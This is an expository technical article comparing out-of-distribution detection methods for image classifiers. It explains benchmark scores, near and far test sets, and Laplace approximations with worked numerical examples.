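# Out-of-distribution detection with deep ensembles, Laplace approximations and outlier exposure: how they compare on image benchmarks

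## The detection task, its benchmarks and its scores

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the data the model learned from. An image classifier, for example, learns from labelled pictures that belong to a fixed list of classes, such as ten kinds of animal and vehicle. If it is then given a photograph of a mountain, it has no output for "none of these", so it returns a label such as "ship" or "deer", and may well give that label a probability of 95%. An OOD detector is a rule that flags such images before anyone acts on the label.

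In-distribution images come from the same source as the training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from another source and show none of the trained classes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), attributes the problem to the closed-set assumption, under which a model is trained on cats and dogs as if nothing else existed. Without that assumption, there is no limit to the number of unknown classes, so no collection of examples can cover them all.

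*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) illustrates the risk with a medical diagnosis model that classifies difficult cases with high confidence when it should pass them to a human. Several certification authorities now regard OOD detection as an essential step in certifying machine-learning systems, according to *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024). The software library and benchmark *probly* (2026) also treats OOD detection as a standard test of the quality of a method's uncertainty estimates, on the reasoning that a model should be least certain about images from a source it never trained on.

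### The ordinary network and its confidence

Take a neural network with weights θ and c classes. For each image it computes c real numbers, the logits z_1 to z_c, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_c))

The p_k are all positive and sum to one. Training adjusts θ so that the correct class gets a high probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −log p_y for an image whose correct class is y, summed over the training set. Most training runs add weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² that keeps the weights small.

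This recipe has a Bayesian reading, which Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, set out before they compare several OOD detectors. The summed cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, the probability of the training labels given the weights. Now suppose that, before any data arrive, each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance s². Minus the logarithm of that prior is

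‖θ‖² / (2s²) + constant

and this is exactly weight decay with λ = 1/s². Strong weight decay therefore means a narrow prior. Bayes' rule makes the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data, proportional to likelihood times prior. So the weights that minimise the total loss are also the most probable weights under the posterior, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. A MAP network is an ordinary network with one set of weights. The name is worth having because it marks what ordinary training throws away: the posterior spreads over many settings of the weights, and training keeps only its peak.

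The network's confidence is the largest of the p_k, which is at least 10% with ten classes and at least 1% with a hundred. Hendrycks and Gimpel called this score the maximum softmax probability and proposed flagging every image whose score falls below a chosen threshold. This method needs no retraining and almost no extra computation, and it is the standard baseline for later methods. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls the baseline nontrivial to surpass.

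Softmax confidence is an awkward score because softmax uses the exponential function, which grows fast, so modest changes in the logits produce large changes in the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Tripling them to 6, 3 and 0 raises the first class to 95%, although the order of the classes and the relative sizes of the gaps between logits stay the same. A network with large logits will therefore have high confidence whether or not it is justified. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed Gaussian noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

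The baseline still works despite this, because a threshold rule only requires the confidence on noise to be lower than the confidence on real digits, and for most real digits it was.

### Scoring a detector

Two scores dominate the literature, and both are easy to work out by hand. Suppose a classifier gives 20 in-distribution test images these confidences, in per cent:

99, 98, 97, 96, 95, 94, 93, 92, 91, 90, 88, 86, 84, 82, 80, 76, 72, 66, 60, 42

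and gives 10 OOD images these:

89, 78, 70, 63, 55, 50, 45, 40, 35, 30

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Lower is better. Here, the detector must accept 19 of the 20 in-distribution images, so the threshold is 60, which excludes only the in-distribution image at 42. Four of the 10 OOD images also score above 60 (89, 78, 70 and 63), so FPR95 is 40%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", because in-distribution images are the positive class and an accepted OOD image is therefore a false positive.

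AUROC looks at every threshold at once. It is the chance that a random in-distribution image gets a higher confidence than a random OOD image, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. With 20 familiar and 10 OOD images there are 200 pairs to check. The OOD image at 89 lies below 10 of the familiar images. The one at 78 lies below 15, the one at 70 below 17 and the one at 63 below 18. The images at 55, 50 and 45 each lie below 19, and the last three lie below all 20. That adds up to 177 correctly ordered pairs, and 177/200 is 88.5%. (The full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, refers to a plot of the share of familiar images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold slides. The area under that curve equals the pair probability.)

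So the same detector has a respectable AUROC of 88.5% but an FPR95 of 40%, meaning it accepts 40% of the OOD images. FPR95 depends on the least confident familiar images, while AUROC depends on the whole ordering. If the score of a single familiar image falls from 60 to 52, the threshold falls with it, the detector accepts a fifth OOD image, and FPR95 rises to 50%. The same change reverses the order of only one pair of images, so AUROC falls only to 88%. Real test sets hold thousands of images, so a single image changes the scores much less, but the two metrics still measure different things.

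FPR95 depends on which images count as positive, and papers differ on this. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) count in-distribution images as positive. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) count OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. In the example, catching 95% of ten OOD images means catching all ten, so the threshold has to be above 89, and the rule then flags ten of the 20 in-distribution images. This gives an FPR95 of 50%, whereas the same confidences gave 40% with in-distribution images as positive. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because swapping the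 classes and reversing the score doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly.

If in-distribution images are the positives, the threshold depends only on in-distribution images, which whoever trained the classifier already has. If OOD images are the positives, setting the threshold requires OOD images, but FPR95 then measures how often in-distribution images are wrongly flagged when 95% of OOD images are detected, which a safety engineer may care about more. FPR95 values from papers that use different conventions can't be compared directly to decide which method is better.

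Neither score depends on how common OOD images are, but the usefulness of both scores in practice does. If the detector above, at its threshold of 60, runs on 10,000 images of which 100 are OOD, it flags 60 of the OOD images and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 familiar ones. About one flag in nine is correct. For this reason Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of OOD images. That dependence makes it hard to compare across papers that use different proportions.

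With the scores in hand, the baseline's first results make more sense. These are some of the pairs that Hendrycks and Gimpel tried:

| Trained on | OOD images | AUROC | Average confidence on the OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | Scene photographs | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | Scene photographs | 91% | 56% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
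| MNIST | Typeface characters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |

The last two columns contain all the evidence for the baseline and most of the evidence against it. Confidence ranks the images fairly well, but it is badly wrong as a probability of being right, because every answer on these images is wrong.

The last of the scores addresses the face value. Calibration error, usually ECE for "expected calibration error", is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. One sorts the test images into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of images in it:

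ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a network classifies 100 images. Sixty fall in a bin with average confidence 95%, and the network gets 54 of them right, an accuracy of 90%. The other 40 fall in a bin with average confidence 65%, and it gets 30 right, an accuracy of 75%. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, so ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7%. Because ECE averages absolute gaps, overconfidence in one bin does not cancel underconfidence in another. Kristiadi and colleagues use 15 bins.

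ECE is no substitute for a detection score. It needs a correct label for every image, so it normally covers only in-distribution images. Halving all thirty confidences in the worked example would greatly change the classifier's calibration but leave FPR95 and AUROC unchanged, because the order would be the same. A classifier can also have an ECE of zero on its own test set and still assign 99% confidence to noise.

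### The training sets and what they meet

Most comparisons of these methods use five small data sets for training. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows clothing. SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers, with the ten digits as classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs of everyday objects and animals, in ten and a hundred classes respectively. Each CIFAR data set has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. The SVHN and CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels.

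None of these came with OOD images. The habit, which goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel, is to borrow: train on one existing data set and test on another whose classes do not overlap. Kristiadi and colleagues pair them like this:

| Training set | OOD test sets |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, handwritten letters, Hiragana characters, greyscale CIFAR-10, uniform noise, smooth noise |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST, handwritten letters, Hiragana characters, greyscale CIFAR-10, uniform noise, smooth noise |
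| SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, classrooms, three-channel Fashion-MNIST, uniform noise, smooth noise |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, CIFAR-100, classrooms, three-channel Fashion-MNIST, uniform noise, smooth noise |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, classrooms, three-channel Fashion-MNIST, uniform noise, smooth noise |

Uniform noise draws each pixel independently at random. Smooth noise starts from the in-distribution test images, shuffles their pixels, blurs the result and rescales the contrast, leaving soft blobs that depict nothing. The greyscale and three-channel versions exist because a network built for one colour channel cannot take three, and vice versa.

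These test sets vary widely in difficulty. Some handwritten letters are nearly impossible to tell from digits, since an "o" looks like a zero. Separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 is hard for a similar reason. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the two have no classes in common, but that CIFAR-10 includes automobiles and trucks while CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks. Random pixels are among the easiest to detect because they don't resemble photographs.

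Averaging over a row hides these differences between sets. Two of the six sets in most rows are synthetic noise (two of five for CIFAR-100), so a method can improve its average FPR95 substantially by handling only noise better. How useful that is depends on how often the classifier will encounter noise.

### Near and far

The benchmark suite OpenOOD tries to bring order to this by splitting OOD test sets into two groups. In its first version, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, near sets differ from the training images only in the classes they show, while far sets also differ visibly in style. The current lists come from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*:

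| Training set | Near OOD sets | Far OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. ImageNet-200 keeps 200 of them, so experiments need less compute. Tiny ImageNet is another 200-class subset, with low-resolution images. Textures contains images of surface patterns, and Places365 contains scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet categories outside the standard 1,000, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. iNaturalist contains images of plants, and OpenImage-O is drawn from a large general photo collection.

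For CIFAR, the split into near and far datasets is based on what the images show. Tiny ImageNet is near because it contains objects, as CIFAR does. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are near each other and even come from the same parent collection, so a detector can hardly use style to tell them apart. Digits, textures and scenes are far. ImageNet's thousand classes are so diverse that there is no clear sense in which plants are further from them than the contents of NINCO. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran existing detectors on the candidate datasets and used the scores to put the hard ones in the near group and the easy ones in the far group.

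The claim that near sets are harder than far sets is therefore close to true by definition for ImageNet, whereas for CIFAR it is an empirical finding that does not always hold. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, the plain confidence baseline has a higher AUROC on the near sets (80.3%) than on the far sets (77.8%).

The lists of near and far datasets have also changed between versions. Yang and colleagues used Textures, MNIST and SVHN as the far sets for ImageNet and kept iNaturalist and OpenImage-O out of that group, but a year later both were in it. For a classifier trained on MNIST, the first version classed Fashion-MNIST as near because digits and clothes share a similar background style, even though their content differs. In 2026, *probly* still follows the later grouping for ImageNet, with iNaturalist and Textures as its far sets. The distinction is still useful because it roughly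 separates detectors that pick up a change of style from those that pick up a change of content. But it is partly a convention, so a claim that a method "wins on far OOD" needs to specify which datasets were counted as far.

A more basic problem is that some images labelled OOD show classes the model was trained on. *In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, examined the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet. One of them, Species, has fungi as its largest group, and ImageNet has a class called "mushroom". A detector that accepts a mushroom as familiar is correct but is marked wrong. If one OOD image in five shows a trained class, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images will have an FPR95 of about 19%. A detector could score lower only by wrongly rejecting more of the mislabelled images. OpenOOD removes such images where they are found. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark,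 Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365.

### Blurred dogs

Definitions differ on whether a photograph of a dog taken through fog is out-of-distribution, since it is unlike the training images but still shows a dog. Valdenegro-Toro's definition covers any input dissimilar to the training set, which would include an image with thick enough fog. Zhang and colleagues count such images as in-distribution because "dog" is still one of the classifier's classes. Under their definition, which fits the one given at the start, OOD detection means declining to answer, which distinguishes it from robustness to corruption, where the system must still answer correctly.

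Kristiadi and colleagues test robustness on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of damage, such as snow, motion blur and changed brightness, each at five levels of severity. Since every image has a correct label, the scores are accuracy and ECE. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a well-known experiment of this type in which ECE grows with the severity of the damage, and grows least for ensembles. People sometimes cite this result as evidence that ensembles are good at detecting foreign classes, but it only shows how well they are calibrated on damaged images.

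The two goals can conflict. When fog makes the classifier less accurate, a well-calibrated confidence should fall, but a detector that thresholds confidence will then flag a dog in fog as out-of-distribution. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the in-distribution side of the full ImageNet test. The baseline's AUROC against the near sets dropped from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors lost more than ten points. These detectors seem to respond in good part to any departure from the usual look of the training images.

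### Three answers to overconfidence

If a MAP network is too confident on out-of-distribution images, one can change how the prediction uses the weights, how many networks contribute to it, or what data they train on.

The Bayesian approach, as Kristiadi and colleagues describe it, averages the class probabilities over the whole posterior instead of relying on a single setting of the weights, so the average is less confident where plausible weights disagree. The exact posterior can't feasibly be computed for a neural network, so a Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the MAP weights. A deep ensemble gets its disagreement more crudely, by training several networks from different random starts, and averages their class probabilities. Outlier exposure, proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, keeps a single network but adds a second set of training images from outside the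 task, on which the network is trained to give every class equal probability.

Valdenegro-Toro lists three desirable properties of an OOD method: it is easy to apply to a trained model, requires no retraining, and does not worsen ordinary classification. A Laplace approximation can start from a trained network. A deep ensemble multiplies the training compute by the number of members. Outlier exposure needs at least a round of fine-tuning, and someone has to choose the outlier images.

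## Laplace approximations: putting a distribution on the weights

Training leaves a network with one setting of its weights, but many other settings would fit the training images about as well. For example, a classifier might learn "ship" and "deer" from photographs in which every ship sits on blue water and every deer stands in green woodland. One setting separates the classes by colour, another by outline, and both get every training image right. On a photograph of a blue mountain, the first setting gives "ship" a probability of 97% and the second gives it 40%. Nothing in the training images favours either setting, so a sensible prediction is the average, about 68%. A network that finished training at the first setting would give 97%. On a photograph of a ship at sea, both settings give "ship" a high probability, so the average is high too.

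That is the Bayesian case in miniature. In full, the average runs over the whole posterior:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | data) dθ

Advocates of this view attribute overconfidence to leaving out the integral over the weights. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) say that ordinary networks are highly confident far from their training data primarily because they lack uncertainty about the weights.

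The Laplace approximation is the oldest way of approximating the integral. Pierre-Simon Laplace published it in 1774, and David MacKay carried out the first extensive study of it for neural networks in 1992, according to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). But most researchers who wanted uncertainty estimates used other methods. In *Laplace Redux* (2021), Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to misconceptions that the method is hard to implement, that it must perform worse than its rivals because it is local, or that it is old and too simple. They claim that it can quickly turn an already trained network into a Bayesian one without loss of accuracy.

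### From the loss to a Gaussian

Write L(θ) for the total training loss, the summed cross-entropy plus weight decay:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y_n | x_n, θ) + ‖θ‖² / (2s²)

Up to constants, L(θ) is the negative logarithm of the likelihood times the prior. The posterior is therefore exp(−L(θ)) / Z, where Z makes the distribution integrate to one. Computing Z exactly requires integrating over millions of weights. The Laplace approximation avoids this in three steps.

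First, train the network as usual. This gives the MAP weights θ*, where L is at a minimum.

Second, replace L near θ* by its second-order Taylor expansion:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ*. It measures how sharply the loss curves upward in each direction. There is no first-order term because the slope at a minimum is zero.

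Third, put the expansion back into exp(−L). The exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian, so

p(θ | data) ≈ N(θ*, Σ), with Σ = H⁻¹

The Gaussian is wide where the loss is flat, because many settings of the weights do almost equally well there, and narrow where the loss rises steeply and the data constrain the weights tightly.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, which is the logit of "dog" for every image, and eight of its ten training images show dogs. Without a prior, the loss is 10 log(1 + e^w) − 8w. Its minimum is at w = log 4 ≈ 1.39, where the probability of "dog" is 80%. The second derivative there is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the variance is 1/1.6 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.79. Two standard deviations either side of 1.39 correspond to probabilities between 45% and 95%, a reasonable range for ten images. With 800 dogs in 1,000 images, the minimum is the same, but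 the second derivative is 160 and the standard deviation falls to 0.079.

A prior with variance s² adds 1/s² to the curvature. The same holds for a whole network:

H = (second derivatives of the summed cross-entropy) + I / s²

where I is the identity matrix.

The approximation is Gaussian only because the expansion stops at the second term. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026), which builds on the method, acknowledges that the true posterior may have several peaks and need not be Gaussian around any of them, and describes the result as a pragmatic local estimate around one trained solution. In the ship-and-deer example, if colour and outline correspond to two separate valleys of the loss, a Laplace approximation around one misses the other, because its uncertainty comes only from weights close to θ*. Daxberger and colleagues say that using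 one peak seems to be less of a limitation in practice than one might think. They cite a conjectured explanation, that the map from weights to predictions is so nonlinear that even nearby weights can give quite different predictions.

### The Hessian is too big

For a network with P weights, the Hessian H is a P-by-P matrix, and the Laplace approximation requires its inverse. The network that Daxberger and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 is small by current standards. It takes up 11 MB, which at four bytes per weight is about 2.75 million weights. Its Hessian has some 7.6 trillion entries and would fill about 30 terabytes. Inverting it would take on the order of P³ operations, here about 10^19.

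Nearly everyone starts by dropping part of the Hessian. For a single image, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The second derivative of the cross-entropy then splits into two parts:

JᵀΛJ − Σ_k r_k ∇²z_k

Λ depends only on the predicted probabilities, and with two classes it is the single number p(1 − p). Each r_k is a residual, equal to 1 − p_k for the correct class and −p_k for every other class, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps the first part and drops the second, which involves second derivatives of the whole network.

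Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, discuss the two usual justifications for the Gauss-Newton approximation. One is that the residuals are zero if the network predicts every training label perfectly. Immer et al. consider perfect prediction neither realistic nor desirable, since it indicates overfitting. The other is that the logits' second derivatives are zero if the logits are linear in the weights. A network is not linear in its weights, so under this justification the approximation replaces the network with a linearised copy, which matters a great deal for prediction. The Gauss-Newton matrix also never has negative curvature, whereas the exact Hessian can, and negative curvature would give a negative variance.

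For classification with softmax outputs, the Fisher information matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. To compute it, one draws a label from the model's predicted probabilities, takes the gradient of that label's log-probability, and averages the outer product of the gradient with itself. The *empirical* Fisher uses the true training label instead, which gives a different matrix. If a two-class network assigns 99% probability to the correct class, the image has weight 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 in the ordinary Fisher and 0.01² = 0.0001 in the empirical Fisher. For a misclassified image with 20% on the correct class, the weights are 0.16 in the ordinary Fisher and 0.64 in the empirical one. So on a training set that the network has fitted almost perfectly, the empirical Fisher has less curvature, and the resulting Gaussian is wider.

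None of this makes the matrix smaller. For that, one has to assume that some weights are independent of others.

#### Diagonal and Kronecker forms

The diagonal form keeps only the P numbers on the diagonal, so inverting it means taking P reciprocals. Its cost is that it ignores every correlation between weights, which can ruin exactly the signal that OOD detection needs. Take a two-class model with two features, say "fur" and "ears", that are always active together in the training images. Suppose the data contribute a curvature of 100 and the prior variance is 1:

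H = [101, 100; 100, 101]

The data fix the sum of the two weights but have nothing to say about how to split it between them. A familiar image has features (1, 1). An odd image with fur and no ears has features (1, 0). The variances of the logit are:

| Image | Full Hessian | Diagonal form |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: fur and ears | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Unfamiliar: fur, no ears | 0.502 | 0.010 |

The full matrix gives the unfamiliar image fifty times the variance of the familiar one, while the diagonal form gives it half the familiar image's variance. Real networks are less extreme, but they commonly have features that tend to be active together.

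The Kronecker-factored form, or KFAC, is the usual compromise. It treats different layers as independent but keeps correlations within a layer. For one layer, let a be the vector of inputs to the layer and g the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's outputs. The layer's block of the Fisher is the average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ), where ⊗, the Kronecker product, replaces each entry of the first matrix by that entry times the whole second matrix. KFAC assumes that a and g are independent and averages them separately:

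block ≈ A ⊗ G, with A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ

In the example above, A records that fur and ears occur together, so the unfamiliar image keeps its larger variance.

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Its full block has 69 billion entries, whereas A and G together have about 524,000. The inverse of A ⊗ G is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so inversion takes fewer than 10^9 operations instead of roughly 10^16. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* credits a 2018 paper by Ritter and colleagues with bringing KFAC to Laplace approximations. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) uses KFAC for ResNet-50, a standard image network with 25 million weights.

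The prior adds I/s² to the curvature A ⊗ G, and the sum, which has to be inverted, is not itself a Kronecker product. A common shortcut, called damping, adds I/s to each factor and uses (A + I/s) ⊗ (G + I/s) instead, which equals the correct sum plus two cross terms. If A and G are single numbers, 10 and 0.1, and s = 1, then the correct curvature is 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 2, while the shortcut gives 11 × 1.1 = 12.1, so the variance is about a sixth of what it should be. *A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2024) argues that damping is harmless in optimisation but makes a posterior artificially narrow. Immer and colleagues avoid the error by computing the eigenvalues of the two factors and adding 1/s² to their products, which is exact.

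### Only the last layer

A more drastic simplification is to apply the Laplace approximation to the final linear layer and leave all the earlier layers at their MAP values. The earlier layers then act as a fixed function φ(x) that turns an image into a list of d features. With two classes, the logit is

z = wᵀφ(x)

where w contains the last layer's weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, with the features as inputs, and its Hessian is easy to write down:

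H = Σ_n p_n(1 − p_n) φ_n φ_nᵀ + I / s²

The logit really is linear in w, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact Hessian and nothing is lost by using it. The posterior over w is N(w*, H⁻¹), and since z is a linear function of w, it has a Gaussian distribution too, with mean w*ᵀφ(x) and variance

v = φ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(x)

The method runs the training images through the network once, sums p(1 − p)φφᵀ over them, adds the prior term and inverts the resulting matrix. For each test image, it then computes the features, the usual logit and v. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), which applies the method to a statistical model of benchmark scores, reports that the reduced problem takes little computation and is numerically stable.

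The formula for v also shows which images count as unfamiliar. H is built from the training features, so v is small when φ(x) points in a direction that many training images share, and large when few share it. Images that the network classified with near-certainty in training add little to H, because their p(1 − p) is close to zero. As φ(x) gets longer, v grows with the square of its length, while the logit grows only in proportion to it. The theorems that Kristiadi and colleagues prove about confidence far from the data build on this difference.

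In their 2020 paper, Kristiadi and colleagues give d = 2,048 for ResNet-152, a large image network, so a last-layer approximation with two classes requires inverting only one 2,048-by-2,048 matrix. With k classes the matrix has dk rows, or about two million for ImageNet's thousand classes. At that size, even the last layer needs the Kronecker form, with one factor of size 2,048 and another of size 1,000.

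Last-layer Laplace treats the features as fixed. If the earlier layers map a photograph of a mushroom to the features of a typical dog, v will be as small as it is for a dog, and no treatment of the last layer can correct this. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, list among the method's disadvantages that it ignores uncertainty about the features and tends to be overconfident unless something constrains them. They rate it low for OOD detection, meaning near or below the plain confidence baseline, and medium for calibration. They caution that these ratings are only indicative because they draw on studies with different networks and data.

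### From weights to a prediction

The obvious way to predict with a Gaussian over the weights is to draw several sets of weights from it, run the network with each set and average the class probabilities. Ten or twenty draws are standard.

Predicting by sampling can go badly wrong when the approximation covers all the weights. Immer and colleagues took a network with 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, fitted a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation and predicted by sampling from it. Accuracy fell to 21.7%, where guessing gives 10%. AUROC against SVHN, with the entropy of the prediction as the score, fell from 79.2% to 68.9%.

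Their diagnosis uses a toy problem in which the label switches from 0 to 1 as x crosses zero. The model is 5 tanh(wx + b), and only positive slopes w fit the data. The true posterior has no mass on negative slopes, but the Gaussian is symmetric about its centre and puts some mass on w < 0, where the model predicts the classes the wrong way round. In a network with millions of weights, the Gaussian can put mass on bad weights in many more ways. The loss at the sampled weights is far higher than the quadratic expansion implies, and the resulting predictions are nearly useless.

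The remedy follows from the earlier remark about Gauss-Newton. The curvature belongs to a linearised network, so one should predict with the linearised network as well:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

This model is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the image. With the same posterior and this change alone, Immer and colleagues got an accuracy of 81.4% and an AUROC of 84.3%. So the Gaussian was adequate, and the failure came from combining it with the wrong model. The result also explains some earlier successes with sampling. Sampling from the damped posterior, which is too narrow, gave an accuracy of 80.8% because the draws stayed close to θ*. But the AUROC was 78.3%, slightly worse than for the MAP network, so the narrower posterior did not improve detection.

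Under the linearised model, each logit is Gaussian, with mean equal to the MAP network's logit and variance v = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ. For a last-layer approximation, J(x) is the feature vector and the linearisation is exact.

#### The probit formula

One integral remains. With two classes, the prediction is the average of the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) over a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, and it has no exact closed form. The trick is that σ has nearly the same shape as Φ, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Matching their slopes at zero gives σ(z) ≈ Φ(z√(π/8)). And for Φ the average is known exactly: averaging Φ(az) over the Gaussian gives Φ(am / √(1 + a²v)). Setting a² = π/8 and converting back to σ, one gets

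p ≈ σ( m / √(1 + (π/8) v) )

The Laplace approximation thus takes the ordinary logit and divides it by a number that grows with the variance. For a logit of 4:

| Variance v | Divisor | Rescaled logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 1.80 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 6.35 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The last row is easy to check another way. A variance of 100 is a standard deviation of 10, and about 66% of a Gaussian with mean 4 and standard deviation 10 lies above zero. Most of the plausible logits are far enough from zero that the model gives a probability near 0 or 1, so the average probability must be close to 66%.

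Dividing the logit by a positive number never changes its sign, so with two classes the predicted label stays the same for every image. Kristiadi and colleagues emphasize in the 2020 paper that the user therefore keeps the trained network's accuracy and changes only its confidence.

For OOD detection, whether the order of the images changes matters more than how far confidence drops. If v were the same for all images, confidence would drop everywhere but AUROC and FPR95 would not change. Detection improves only if v is larger for OOD images. Suppose an OOD image has logit 4 and v = 10, and a familiar image has logit 2.5 and v = 0.5. The MAP network gives them 98% and 92%, so the OOD image wrongly gets the higher confidence. The probit formula gives 86% and 91%, which corrects the order. A Laplace approximation can greatly lower average confidence on OOD images and still rank them no better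 than before.

With more than two classes, one option is the extended probit approximation, which divides each logit by its own √(1 + (π/8)v_k) and then applies softmax. It ignores correlations between the logits, and because the divisors can differ between classes, the guarantee that the predicted label stays the same no longer strictly holds. Another option is to sample the logits, which takes far less computation than sampling whole networks because there are only as many logits as classes. A third, the Laplace bridge, converts the Gaussian over logits into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities, so it gives a spread around the prediction as well as an average.

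### Setting the prior variance

In principle, weight decay already fixes the prior variance s², but most users of the method train the network with whatever weight decay works and then choose s² again. This is slightly inconsistent, since θ* is no longer the most probable setting of the weights under the new prior. But it is convenient, because users often have only a downloaded network and no record of how it was trained.

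The choice of s² matters most in directions where the data contribute little curvature. If the data contribute curvature h, the variance of the weights in that direction is 1/(h + 1/s²), so s² has little effect when h is large, and the variance equals s² when h is zero. In the fur-and-ears example, raising s² from 1 to 10 leaves the variance for the familiar image at 0.010 but raises it for the unfamiliar one from 0.5 to 5. Kristiadi and colleagues show that confidence never rises as s² grows, and that the MAP network is recovered as s² goes to zero. But in a real network, a very large s² also makes the model underconfident on familiar images, because they too have some component along poorly determined directions.

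Daxberger and colleagues review three ways to choose.

The **validation likelihood** method picks the s² that gives the correct labels of held-out in-distribution images the highest average log-probability. It is simple, and Ritter and colleagues used it. But because the held-out images are all in-distribution, the criterion doesn't measure how the model behaves on other inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues found that it tends to leave the model overconfident on outliers.

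**Marginal likelihood.** The constant Z from the derivation is the probability of the training labels under the model as a whole, averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation supplies an estimate of it:

log Z ≈ log-likelihood at θ* − ‖θ*‖² / (2s²) − ½ log det(s²H)

Increasing s² shrinks the second term, because a wide prior penalizes large weights less. It increases the third, because a wide prior spreads its probability over many settings that the data rule out. The best s² balances these two effects, and is about 2.4 in the one-weight example with ten images if w stays at 1.39. This method needs no held-out data and can run during training, updating s² every few passes through the data. Most other approximations to the posterior don't provide an estimate of Z.

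**Auxiliary outliers.** Kristiadi and colleagues add a second set of images from outside the task and choose s² to maximise

average log-probability of the correct labels on held-out images + α × average entropy on the outliers

Entropy is highest when all classes have equal probability, so the second term rewards an even spread on the outliers. They set α to 0.25 and use uniform noise as the outliers. Like outlier exposure, this gives the model a little information from outside the training data, but it tunes only one number instead of retraining the whole network.

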